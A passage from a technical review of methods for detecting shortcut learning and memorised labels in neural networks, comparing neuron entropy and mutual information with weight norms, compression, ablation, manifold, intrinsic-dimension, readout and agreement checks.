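Bansal and colleagues tested shortcuts that occur naturally in biographies and photographs, but tested example-level memorisation only with shuffled labels. The lowest nonzero noise level they used was also fairly high, at a quarter of the labels. Later work may not have filled this gap. Prashanth and colleagues, for example, discuss the high-entropy result in their study of language models but say they did not test it.

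Random label errors may be a poor substitute for human ones. CIFAR-10N is a version of CIFAR-10 in which 747 online workers together supplied three labels for each training image. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) studied a set of these labels in which 17–18% were wrong. Some of the wrong labels matched the nearest cluster of similar images, and networks could learn them from the other images in that cluster. Errors of this kind need less memorisation than random ones, so they would probably raise diversity less.

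Deliberately wrong labels can still contain a pattern. When Baygorrea and Gomes replaced every MNIST label with a randomly chosen wrong one, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The networks had learned something about the true classes, because each wrong label rules out one digit. Shuffling all the labels, as Bansal and colleagues did, removes this information.

In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) ran the closest test on natural errors. For each training example, they multiplied the network's prediction error by the activations that feed into the last layer. The product gives the change that training on that example would make to the last layer's weights. They then calculated the effective rank of these changes, which is high when the examples change the weights in many different directions.

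On CIFAR-10N, about 40% of the evaluated images had wrong labels. When effective rank peaked, mislabelled images made up 94 of the 100 images that contributed most to it. The signal was much weaker across all the images, where a randomly chosen mislabelled image contributed more than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one only about 61% of the time. In experiments with random label errors, effective rank fell again once the network had fitted the wrong labels, so a measurement on the finished network could miss the peak. The method also requires labels, and because it mixes errors with activations, it doesn't show that natural labelling mistakes make the activations themselves more diverse.

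Bathula and Joshi also checked whether their measure was just detecting difficult images. They randomly replaced half the CIFAR-10 labels and found that correctly labelled images with a high loss contributed almost nothing to effective rank, while memorised images with wrong labels contributed a lot. This suggests that a test calibrated on wrong labels might not detect when a network memorises rare but correctly labelled examples.

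Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, studied unusual images using activations alone. They scored each neuron by how much one training image stood out from the rest:

UnitMem = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for altered versions of the image that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other images. A score of 1 means that only one image activates the neuron. In networks trained on unlabelled images, neurons with high scores appeared in every layer, and the highest scores tended to come from atypical images. In the later layers of a network trained with labels, most neurons responded to whole classes instead.

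A neuron with a score of 1 would have very low entropy. If only one input in 10,000 activates it, its entropy is about 0.0015 bits, and it might never respond to held-out inputs. A network that stores rare images in dedicated neurons could therefore look less diverse, even though it is memorising single examples. Wang and colleagues didn't measure entropy or MI, so how often this happens is unknown.

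Research on language models also gives mixed hints. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found noisier activations in models that had memorised wrong answers, which fits the high-entropy prediction. But *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) cites a finding that models more easily memorise text sequences with low intrinsic dimension, which vary in fewer independent ways.

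## Judging a model against reference networks

A network's average entropy depends on the number of bins, the type of neuron and the task, as well as on anything the network has memorised, so a value of 3 bits can't be called high or low on its own. More diversity isn't always better, because the two faults push the measures in opposite directions. In the concentric-circles example, the network that learned the real boundary had entropies between those of the two faulty networks. A tester can therefore recognise a healthy network only by comparing it with others.

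Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that a tester must know in advance either that one of the networks generalises well or which kind of memorisation to expect. Knowing that one network generalises well is more useful, because the tester can then see in which direction a suspect network differs from it. A tester who knows only which kind of memorisation to expect can rank several networks from most to least affected, but even the least affected may rely heavily on a shortcut.

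The circles are also the only task on which Bansal and colleagues induced both faults in one design. Their coloured digits had two classes, their shuffled digits had ten, and their two film-review experiments used different training sets. For realistic data, the idea that healthy networks lie between the two faulty kinds is therefore partly inferred from separate experiments.

### Training the reference networks

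A reference network has the same design as the suspect network, but the tester knows what kind of memorisation it has and how much. Bansal and colleagues don't set out a procedure for diagnosing a network this way, but their experiments suggest one:

1. Copy the suspect network's design, pretrained weights (if any), optimiser, learning rate and length of training.
2. Prepare healthy training data, with correct labels and no cue that goes with the label by accident.
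3. Make a shortcut series by planting a cue in a rising fraction α of the examples, with several values close to 1, and a noise series by shuffling a rising fraction β of the labels.
4. Train at least five networks for each setting, each with a different random seed.
5. Confirm that each network has the intended fault, using a shifted test set for the shortcut series and accuracy on the shuffled training labels for the noise series.
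6. Measure all the networks, including the suspect one, on the same unlabelled inputs, with the same layers, bins and MI estimator.
7. Report the average entropy and MI of each network, and how much they vary between seeds.

The second step is the hardest because, if the tester trains the "healthy" references on the suspect network's own data and that data contains an unnoticed shortcut, the references will probably learn it too. The suspect network will then look normal. To avoid this, the tester needs data in which the cue is absent or balanced, which means already knowing something about the cue. Measuring activations was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

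The references also represent only the faults that the tester planted. A coloured background might affect neurons differently from a telltale word or a camera artefact, so it makes sense to plant a cue similar to the suspected one, or to try two cues and check whether the results agree. The type of label noise may also matter. Baygorrea and Gomes tracked a statistic of their networks' predictions that is low when a prediction is either very uncertain or very confident. In 280 additional training runs, the statistic behaved much as in their main experiment when the wrong labels were random. When every altered label changed to the next class, so that a 3 became a 4, it peaked within the first two passes through the data. They studied predictions, not activations, but the result is a reason not to assume that shuffled labels can stand in for systematic labelling errors.

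Training reference networks takes a moderate amount of computation when the models are small. Bansal and colleagues trained 50 DistilBERT networks across their two film-review experiments, which took about 90 hours on a single graphics processor. Feldman and Zhang needed thousands of networks to score individual examples. Still, a developer who has only a finished network and no training data can't produce references.

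### Allowing for differences between seeds

Two networks with the same design and data will differ slightly because of their random seeds. This variation is easy to confuse with the variation among neurons within one network, which Bansal and colleagues' box plots show. Each box has a notch marking a 95% confidence interval around the median. By the usual formula, if the middle half of 768 neurons spans 1 bit of entropy, the notch extends only about 0.06 bits either side of the median. This interval doesn't show how far the median would move if the network were retrained with a new seed.

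The distributions for different networks also overlap widely. Suppose the neuron entropies of two networks follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 bit and averages 0.5 bits apart. A neuron picked at random from the more diverse network will have higher entropy than one picked from the other network only 64% of the time. Averages over hundreds of neurons vary much less, but Bansal and colleagues warn that practitioners could have trouble distinguishing networks whose α differs by as much as 0.5.

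The number of healthy references limits how confident the tester can be. If the suspect network is also healthy, it is equally likely to hold any rank when the networks are sorted by entropy. It would therefore have the lowest entropy one time in six with five references, and one time in 11 with ten. Without further assumptions, the tester needs at least 20 references to bring that chance below 5%.

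Fewer reference networks are needed if we assume that their average entropies follow a bell curve. Suppose five healthy references have average entropies of 2.95, 2.97, 3.02, 3.06 and 3.10 bits. A 95% prediction interval for a sixth healthy network then runs from about 2.83 to 3.21 bits. A suspect network at 2.88 bits is unremarkable because it falls within this interval, even though its entropy is lower than that of all five references. A network at 2.75 bits falls outside the interval and is worth testing directly for a shortcut.

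### The four combinations

Once the tester knows the healthy range, the suspect network can be above or below it on each measure:

| | MI below the healthy range | MI above the healthy range |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy above the healthy range | Suggests memorised examples | No established reading |
| Entropy below the healthy range | No established reading | Suggests a shortcut |

Bansal and colleagues' hypotheses cover only two of these combinations. When entropy and MI are both low, the cause may be silent neurons or neurons that respond to only a few training images.

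High entropy with high MI could come from a shortcut whose cue varies by degree. Suppose the horses in a training set appear in brighter photographs than the cows, and many neurons copy the brightness. Their activations will spread over many bins, giving high entropy, and will share nearly all their information, giving high MI. A tester who looked only at entropy would suspect memorised examples. This explanation is an inference, because Bansal and colleagues planted only cues with two values. Estimation errors can also produce either of the unexplained combinations.

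A network inside the healthy range on both measures can still be unhealthy, because it may combine the two faults. When the measures agree on a fault, they aren't independent evidence, because both come from the same activations and the entropy of two neurons limits how much binned information they can share.

### Ranking networks with Kendall's τ

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether entropy and MI can rank networks by how well they generalise. They compared each ranking with one based on labelled data, using Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of networks that the two rankings put in the same order:

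τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

Five networks form ten pairs. If the order is A, B, C, D, E by accuracy and A, C, B, D, E by entropy, the two rankings disagree only on the pair B and C and agree on the other nine, so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0 on average.

The table lists all the results, including those for three weight norms. Bansal and colleagues did not calculate the path norm for language models, because there is no established way to do so.

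| Compared with | Entropy | MI | 2-norm | Frobenius norm | Path norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment Adjectives, accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.40 | – |
| Shuffled MNIST, accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shuffled IMDb, accuracy | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | −1.00 | – |
| Bias-in-Bios, compression | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.33 | −0.20 | – |
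| Bias-in-Bios, gap in correct predictions | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.07 | – |
| Bias-in-Bios, sufficiency gap | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.07 | – |

The sufficiency gap measures how much people's true occupations depend on gender among those the network classifies the same way, for example as teachers. Entropy and MI agreed well with accuracy in the four experiments with planted faults, but much less well with the three measures of gender bias.

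Those three measures also disagree with one another, so no ranking could match all three. In the experiments of Orgad and colleagues, scrubbing gender words from the biographies made gender hardest to read from the activations, but subsampling produced a much smaller sufficiency gap (1.22 versus 4.93). In Bansal and colleagues' rankings, the correlation between compression and each of the two gaps was only τ = 0.47.

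### How little five or six networks prove

The values of τ are consistent with rankings of five networks in the experiments with planted faults and six in Bias-in-Bios. Bansal and colleagues trained networks with several seeds for each setting, so they presumably ranked the averages, which would hide any overlap between individual networks.

Five networks have 120 possible orderings. One gives a τ of 1.00, five give at least 0.80, and 14 give at least 0.60. A random ranking would therefore match or beat entropy's result on Sentiment Adjectives about 4% of the time, and its result on Shuffled IMDb about 12% of the time. Six networks have 720 possible orderings, and 49 of them (about 7%) give at least 0.60, the best result for either measure on Bias-in-Bios. Half of the 720 give at least 0.07, so MI's agreement with the gap in correct predictions is no better than chance.

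Luck is still a poor explanation for the results of the four planted-fault experiments taken together. All four came out in the direction Bansal and colleagues had predicted from the circles, and random rankings would very rarely do so well all four times.

A more serious limitation is that a high τ shows that entropy responds to the planted fault, but not that it can rank networks that differ in other ways. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) warn against testing a measure on networks trained with different shares of random labels, because this changes the dataset artificially and the conclusions may not carry over to typical cases. They add that when an experiment varies only one or two settings, one of them can change both the measure and the accuracy even if the two are not directly linked. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments,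 α or β could be such a setting.

### The direction depends on the fault

The positive values for entropy don't show that its relationship with accuracy changes direction. Entropy falls along with accuracy as a shortcut grows stronger, but it rises as label noise increases and accuracy falls. Always preferring higher entropy would therefore give a τ of 1.00 on Colored MNIST but −1.00 on Shuffled MNIST. The preferred direction for MI also changes, with lower values better among shortcut learners and worse among networks that memorise examples.

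Ranking networks by entropy is therefore risky when a collection contains both faults. Suppose a network that relies on a shortcut has an average entropy of 2.4 bits, a healthy one has 3.0 and one that has memorised examples has 3.3. Choosing either the highest or the lowest entropy would select a faulty network. Ranking by distance from a healthy reference network would work here, but only if the tester already has one.

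Calculating a single τ for both groups can also be misleading. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) points out that a measure can rank one group of networks well and another at random, yet have a high overall τ. Testers should therefore report τ separately for each fault.

### Weight norms as an alternative

Bansal and colleagues emphasise that their own measures have positive values throughout, but on the biographies the 2-norm agrees with both gender gaps better than entropy and MI do, with only one of 15 pairs out of order for the sufficiency gap. The 2-norm fails on the planted shortcuts.

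The Frobenius norm's τ is 1.00 on Shuffled MNIST but −1.00 on Shuffled IMDb, although the fault is the same. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a high norm could mean anything, depending on the dataset and model. In their experiments, entropy also changed direction, but only when the fault changed, and a tester who knows the fault can allow for that.

Training settings may explain part of the reversal, since Shuffled MNIST and Shuffled IMDb differed in learning rate as well as in model and data. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on 10,000 small pictures of clothing with varying amounts of label noise. The path norm's trend with increasing noise reversed when the learning rate was 0.001 instead of 0.01. In another test, switching between two common optimisers changed the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1, while the test error barely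 changed.

Norms also did poorly in a much larger comparison. Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 image networks with different combinations of seven settings, such as depth and learning rate, and ranked them by the gap between training and test accuracy. The Frobenius norm had a τ of 0.07 and the path norm 0.37. Even the path norm's score is barely above the 0.36 that Jiang and colleagues calculate for a measure that captured only depth and was otherwise random. They therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differed in just one setting, then averaged the results. The path norm still scored 0.31, while the depth-only measure would score 0.11.

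Nobody appears to have tested entropy and MI this way. One of the problems that Zhang and Louis describe should not affect them. In networks with certain normalisation layers, two training schedules can produce identical outputs at every step but weights of very different sizes. This would at most rescale each neuron's activations, which changes neither measure. A different optimiser or learning rate could still change what the neurons respond to, so the reference networks should be trained with the same settings as the suspect network.

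The point at which training stops matters for a similar reason. With one optimiser, Zhang and Louis saw the path norm keep rising after the network had fitted every training example. They recommend comparing networks at the same milestone, such as when each first reaches 100% training accuracy.

### Networks of different sizes

Bansal and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers on coloured and shuffled digits. Entropy followed the predicted trends at every depth, but its range differed between depths, so they conclude that networks of different capacity are probably not directly comparable. On the shuffled digits, average entropy fell roughly between 2.8 and 3.3 across all depths and noise levels. A shift of 0.2 caused by depth could therefore hide a large difference in label noise or be mistaken for one. The researchers did not vary layer width separately.

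One possible solution is to give each network references of its own size, and to express its entropy as a position between them:

position = (H_healthy − H_suspect) / (H_healthy − H_shortcut)

where H_healthy and H_shortcut are the average entropies of the healthy references and of those trained at α = 1. A value near 0 means that the suspect network resembles the healthy references, and a value near 1 means that it resembles the shortcut references. Two networks of different sizes could then both be halfway, even if their entropies were far apart. Whether halfway means the same degree of reliance on a shortcut in both is untested.

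### Replications and later use

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of Bansal and colleagues' results or used neuron entropy and pairwise MI to diagnose a network outside their study. Prashanth and colleagues cite the work without testing it. Baygorrea and Gomes' November 2026 study covers a similar subject, but it measures information in a network's predictions rather than in its neurons.

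That study is a useful model for a replication. Before the main runs, Baygorrea and Gomes wrote down ten hypotheses and the criteria for judging them. The results supported five and failed to support four, and one could not be tested. Fixing the criteria in advance would also help with entropy and MI, because a tester could otherwise try different layers, bin counts and averages until the expected pattern appears.

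A replication would also take little compute, since the whole study by Bansal and colleagues took about 190 hours of processor time, and they have released their code and datasets. The most informative version would induce both faults in one design on one dataset, vary the optimiser and learning rate, and rank many more networks. With 20 networks, a τ of 0.3 would be less likely to arise by chance than a τ of 0.80 is with five.

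## Checking the result with other activation statistics

No one has yet independently replicated the entropy and mutual information results, so a tester should check a diagnosis based on them against other measurements. Researchers have looked for memorisation in how well a layer's activations compress, how well a network performs when some neurons are turned off, how the activations of each class are arranged, and whether networks trained on the same data agree. Most of them induced example-level memorisation by shuffling labels, as Bansal and colleagues did. None of the studies that introduced these checks also planted a shortcut, so most expectations about how shortcut learners score on them are inferences.

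### Compressing a layer

Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, replaced a layer's activations with a simplified copy and measured how much accuracy the network lost. The activations form a table A, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. A ReLU layer never outputs negative numbers, so they could simplify the table by non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF):

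A ≈ UV

Here V contains k patterns of activation across the layer, and U gives the amount of each pattern in each input. Neither contains negative numbers, so patterns add up but never cancel. With k = 1, all the inputs have the same pattern at different strengths, so they switch on the same neurons. A larger k allows more combinations. The tester replaces A with UV, runs the rest of the network, and plots accuracy against k. A large area under this curve means the network is accurate even with few patterns.

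Even a network that generalises well needs many activation patterns to separate the classes in a mixed batch, so Collins and colleagues used batches of 50 images from a single class. A network that has learned what these images have in common should give them similar activations in the deeper layers. Images that share a random label have nothing relevant in common, so a network that has memorised such labels has to process them with different combinations of neurons, and it loses accuracy sooner as k decreases.

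The main experiment used 60 networks with 11 layers, ten for each of six levels of label randomisation on CIFAR-10. All fitted their training labels perfectly. In the early layers, compression had a similar effect on every network except those trained on completely random labels. In deeper layers, networks trained on more randomised labels lost more accuracy when compressed. In the last convolutional layer, images with the same label clustered together again, as they must if the network classifies them all correctly. With completely random labels, this whole sequence occurred in earlier layers. A tester who measured only one layer could therefore miss the effect.

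This comparison may be flawed. The description of the last layer implies that a "class" here means images with the same training label. If so, a single-class batch for a network trained on random labels contains every kind of object, and such a varied batch might be harder to compress in any network. Collins and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by training 96 networks on correct labels, with different batch sizes, optimisers and penalties on large weights. The area under the NMF curve correlated at −0.82 with the error on new data, so networks that compressed well also tended to generalise well.

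The non-negativity seems to matter. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, can use patterns that cancel. It recovered good accuracy from few patterns even in memorising networks, so it separated them less clearly. (The paper gives PCA's correlation with error as −.064, evidently a misprint for −0.64, since it ranks PCA above another method with −0.61.)

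A shortcut learner should compress well, and therefore look healthy, because a few patterns are enough to carry a simple cue. Park and colleagues found that shortcuts lower a layer's effective rank, which supports this expectation, but nobody appears to have tested it with NMF.

There is also evidence against treating easy compression as a sign of a shortcut. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on data with planted shortcuts, including pairs of digits in which the brighter digit was the cue. They removed between 10% and 90% of the neurons and measured how much accuracy remained on test data without the shortcut. Networks trained with higher learning rates relied less on the cue and were easier to compress. However, the learning rate may have affected reliance on the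 cue and compressibility separately, and removing neurons differs from NMF.

### Switching neurons off

Ablation is a cruder form of compression. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set neurons' activations to zero for every input, one neuron at a time in random order, until all were off. In convolutional networks, which apply each filter across the whole image, they switched off one filter at a time. They recorded accuracy along the way and repeated the process with several random orders.

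They reasoned that a network needs more of its capacity to store unrelated labels than to learn a rule, so randomly removing part of the network is more likely to take out something it needs. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks trained on partly or wholly shuffled labels lost training accuracy sooner than those trained on correct labels, as expected. However, more shuffling did not always make accuracy fall sooner.

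To test whether the effect depended on shuffled labels, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of one design on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, varying only the starting weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate. The five networks that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. In a separate comparison of 96 combinations of training settings, the rank correlation between the area under the ablation curve and test accuracy was 0.91. When they used this area to choose from sets of 48 combinations, they picked the best one only 13% of the time, but one of the best five 83% of the time.

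Training methods can distort ablation results. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, which teaches a network to work without them. Networks trained with dropout on random labels lost little accuracy until the share of ablated neurons passed the share that dropout had removed. A tester should therefore keep ablating neurons well beyond that point. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, also made networks more robust to ablation.

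Ablation results should be related to mutual information, because a network in which many neurons carry the same information can lose some of them without much harm. A shortcut learner with many copies of one cue would then be robust to random ablation and would again look healthy. This prediction is untested, and Morcos and colleagues left the study of test data from a different distribution to future work.

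Compression and ablation normally need labels because they measure accuracy. But if a network fits its training set perfectly, its predictions on the training inputs match the training labels, so a tester who has only the inputs could count how often altering the network changes its predictions. On new inputs, this count would measure the network's sensitivity to the alteration, not its accuracy.

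### The dispute over single neurons

Morcos and colleagues also asked whether the most important neurons are those that respond mainly to one class. They measured class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_other is its average for all the other classes. Selectivity hardly predicted how much the loss on test data rose when they switched a neuron off. On MNIST, the rank correlation was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. They suggested that highly selective neurons might even harm a network, and that studying such neurons to understand it could be misleading.

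Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides what single units do. In a network that recognises 365 kinds of place, they switched off one unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Switching off a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. A unit's selectivity predicted the largest effect on any one class well, although it predicted the effect on overall accuracy poorly, as Morcos and colleagues had found.

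Collins and colleagues raised a different objection. They removed the main patterns that NMF or PCA had found, rather than random neurons, and passed on only what was left. This did the most damage to networks that had not memorised random labels. A network that generalises well can therefore withstand losing random neurons and still depend heavily on a few directions, each combining many neurons.

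The two sets of results are compatible because one concerns random neurons and the other concerns chosen units or patterns. For a diagnosis, the tester should therefore ablate neurons in random order and compare whole curves, without drawing strong conclusions from any single neuron. Recording accuracy by class is also useful. If the test data include examples that contradict a suspected cue, separate curves for those examples could show damage or improvement that an average would hide.

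### Following memorisation through the layers

In each layer, the activations for one class form a cloud of points, with one dimension for each neuron. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how easily flat boundaries can separate these clouds. Their main measure, manifold capacity, is

α_M = P / N

where P is the largest number of classes that N dimensions can hold while a flat boundary can still separate most random divisions of the classes into two groups. (This α_M has nothing to do with shortcut strength.) Capacity is higher when the clouds are small, have few dimensions and lie in different directions. With 50 examples per class, its lower limit is 0.04. A flat boundary in N dimensions can separate about 2N unrelated points, so if the examples of each class are also unrelated, 50P = 2N.

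Researchers trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, on CIFAR-100 after shuffling half of the labels. They then analysed the images with shuffled labels in two ways, grouping them by the labels used in training and by their true labels. When test accuracy was at its peak, grouping by the shuffled labels gave a capacity near the lower limit, which means that the network had not yet memorised them. When grouped by their true labels, the same images looked much like test images, so the network had learned to recognise their true classes even though their training labels were wrong.

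By the end of training, the clouds for these images in the later layers had become smaller and easier to separate for the shuffled labels, but more tangled for the true labels. The early layers had hardly changed. Stephenson and colleagues then reset a single layer's weights to their values from earlier in training. Resetting only the last convolutional layer gave a network more than 90% as accurate as the best one from early stopping.

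The reset is stronger evidence than a correlation, because resetting the suspected layer largely removed the fault. The result also agrees with Collins and colleagues, who found that memorisation shows in deep layers, and with Feldman and Zhang, who found that most of it happens before the final layer. In Bansal and colleagues' small network, entropy kept rising with label noise only in the second and third layers. A tester looking for memorised labels should therefore concentrate on the deeper layers, just before the final classifier.

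Manifold analysis requires labels, preferably both the training labels and the true ones. Its results also depend on network size. When Stephenson and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of increasing width with 10% label noise, the dimension of the clouds of activations for each class fell, rose and fell again.

In a shortcut learner, each class's activations should form a compact cloud that is easy to separate from the others, as long as the cue matches the label. On a shifted test set, images of one class would split according to the cue. For example, cows on sand might join the cloud of horses. This prediction is plausible but untested with manifold analysis.

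### Intrinsic dimension

Another geometric measure needs no labels. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe them without losing much information. A curved line through a space of 512 dimensions, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 1. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it with a method called TwoNN. For each input i, the method divides the distance to the second-nearest point by the distance to the nearest, giving the ratio μᵢ. With N inputs, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

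d = N / Σᵢ ln μᵢ

In higher dimensions, the second-nearest point tends to be only slightly farther away than the nearest. The median ratio of the second distance to the first should be 2 if d = 1, but about 1.07 if d = 10. The calculation takes a few seconds on a desktop computer, even for thousands of inputs and a very wide layer.

Ansuini and colleagues trained the same small network on MNIST with true and with shuffled labels. The estimated dimension fell towards the output with true labels, but with shuffled labels it grew considerably in the second half of the network and nearly reached its upper limit in the output layer. This matches the high entropy that Bansal and colleagues found after shuffling labels. It is also compatible with the shrinking clouds that Stephenson and colleagues found, because they measured groups of images with the same training label, while TwoNN ignores labels.

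In 14 networks trained on ImageNet with correct labels, the estimated dimension of the last hidden layer ranged from about 12 to 25. Networks with lower dimension tended to have lower test error, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two.

The intrinsic dimension estimate is probably not the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, proved that the true dimension can't increase from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, which holds for almost all standard designs. Yet the estimates often rise in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates closely follow how evenly the activations' variance is spread over directions.

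The TwoNN estimate of dimension depends on more than the variance along straight directions. Ansuini and colleagues created artificial data with the same correlations between neurons as the last hidden layer of VGG-16, and TwoNN gave a dimension about a hundred times higher for these data than for the real activations. A tester can still use the estimate as a score to compare networks, but not as a count of coordinates.

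The TwoNN score would probably be low for a shortcut learner, as effective rank was in Park and colleagues' experiments, but no one seems to have tested it on planted shortcuts. Treating lower scores as better would then favour the faulty network. A low score in the early layers is also weak evidence of a shortcut. When Ansuini and colleagues gave each digit image a random brightness, the estimated dimension of the inputs fell from about 13 to 3, but the network still classified about 98% of test images correctly, so it clearly wasn't relying on brightness.

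### Reading true labels from a memorising network

*Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* probes a memorising network one layer at a time to measure how much information about the true classes remains in its activations. For each class, it applies PCA to the activations of the training images with that label and keeps enough directions to cover 99% of the variance. It then assigns a new image to the class whose directions are closest in angle to the image's activations.

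The readout uses the same wrong labels as the network, but it was usually much more accurate on test images. In one experiment, randomly reassigning 80% of MNIST labels made about 72% of all labels wrong. The network classified 34% of test images correctly, while readouts from its later layers reached over 80%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the figures were about 25% and 75%. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, with four noise levels each, the best readout beat the network in every case but one, a ResNet-18 with 20% of labels reassigned.

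A likely reason is that random errors spread over all the classes. At this noise level, about 28% of the images labelled "seven" really are sevens, and each of the other nine digits makes up about 8%. The true class is still the largest group, so it can dominate the directions that PCA finds, even though the network had to fit every mislabelled image too.

When all the training labels were random, readouts built from the true labels still reached 95% accuracy on MNIST and 69% on Fashion-MNIST, but only 4% on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%. Digits are fairly easy to separate even from raw pixels, so a tester should also apply the same readout to the raw inputs and to an untrained network as baselines.

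A large gap between the readout's accuracy and the network's own suggests that the network has memorised wrong labels on top of useful features. In the paper, relabelling the training set with the best layer's readout and then briefly retraining the network improved accuracy in many cases. Choosing the best layer required some correctly labelled data.

The choice of labels matters more for a shortcut. If the cue matches every training label, a readout built from those labels will probably find the cue too, so balanced labels are more useful. Ravuru and Srivastava's retrained last layer is in effect a readout built from balanced labels, and it helped on toxic comments but not on sentence pairs. A readout can therefore reveal unused features in some shortcut learners, but a small gap doesn't rule out a shortcut.

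### Agreement between retrained networks

A shortcut learner may look like a healthy network on any of these checks except the balanced readout. Comparing the outputs of several networks might avoid this error. The comparison doesn't use activations, so it is also less likely to share the errors of the other measurements.

Attri and Guth measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

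where pₘ is the list of class probabilities that network m gives for an input, p̄ is the average of these lists over M networks, and H is entropy. If two networks are each certain of a different class, JSD is 1 bit. If both give each of the two classes a 50% chance, JSD is zero, because they are unsure in the same way.

The experiment also included 20 networks trained on true labels and 20 trained on random pixels, in addition to the 20 random-label networks, whose predictions conflicted on new images. The true-label networks' predictions differed little from one another on either training or test images. The random-pixel networks' predictions on test images differed about as much as independently chosen classes would. Training all 60 networks took about four hours on one graphics processor.

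Gu and Tresp (2019) found a similar contrast earlier, in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*. They generated images that strongly activated one class in a first network, then compared how other networks classified them. Networks trained on true CIFAR-10 labels gave very similar answers even when their sizes and architectures differed, whereas networks trained on random labels did not, even when only the random seed differed. Disagreement also grew with the share of random labels, so this comparison may indicate how much a network has memorised.

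On ordinary test data, agreement between networks often adds little information beyond their accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) cites earlier work in which the average agreement between networks trained with different seeds often equalled their average accuracy. It also reports that when networks' accuracy on shifted data has a straight-line relationship with their accuracy on ordinary data, their agreement follows the same line. Developers can then estimate accuracy on shifted data without labelling that data. This doesn't always work, because accuracy doesn't always follow a straight line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) notes exceptions in one medical-image dataset and one question-answering dataset.

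Networks that share a shortcut could agree on wrong answers. For example, if 20 networks have all learned to associate sand with horses, they will agree that a cow on sand is a horse. When accuracy on such images is low, high agreement would suggest a shortcut, and low agreement would suggest memorised examples. This is an inference, because Attri and Guth did not include a shortcut condition.

The existing evidence is mixed, since Wimmer and colleagues' networks with a strong colour shortcut gave conflicting answers on uncoloured digits. This is possibly because the networks could not apply their colour rule to these digits, so each network's answer depended on its starting weights. A digit in the wrong colour would still trigger the rule, so the test images should contain a cue that contradicts the label rather than no cue. An experiment with both kinds of image could settle whether this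 explanation is right.

High agreement also doesn't show which wrong rule the networks share. The rule might be a systematic labelling error rather than a surface cue. Comparing different designs could help, because not every design can use every cue. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes images of digits with a white patch in one corner for even numbers and in another for odd ones. An ordinary fully connected network learned to use the patch's position and did badly when the patch moved at random. A design that processes pieces of the image separately was unaffected. Networks of the two designs would probably disagree on images with a misplaced patch, even if every network of the first design agreed.

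### What each check needs

The table lists what each check has detected in experiments, and what it requires apart from reference networks.

| Check | Fault it has detected | Labels | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF compression | Memorised labels | Training labels | None |
| Random ablation | Memorised labels | Training labels | None |
| Manifold analysis | Memorised labels, layer by layer | Training labels, preferably also true ones | None; resetting a layer needs saved weights |
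| Intrinsic dimension | Memorised labels | None | None |
| Readout | Memorised labels; unused features in some shortcut learners | Training labels and a correctly labelled test set; balanced labels for a shortcut | Only the readout |
| Agreement | Memorised labels | None to measure agreement; true labels to compare it with accuracy | Several networks on the same data |

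## Networks that use a shortcut and memorise the exceptions

The two faults often occur together. A shortcut gives the right label for most training examples, and a large network can memorise the rest, which brings its training loss close to zero. Training adjusts the weights only to reduce the loss, so it then does almost nothing to make the network learn the real feature. In the cow and horse example, a network could reach this low loss by using the background and memorising the 500 exceptions, without learning to tell a cow from a horse.

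### A model with three kinds of feature

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, analyse this combination in a simple two-class model. Each label y is −1 or +1. So is the cue, a, which equals y in a fraction ρ of the training examples but is random in the test data. An input has three parts:
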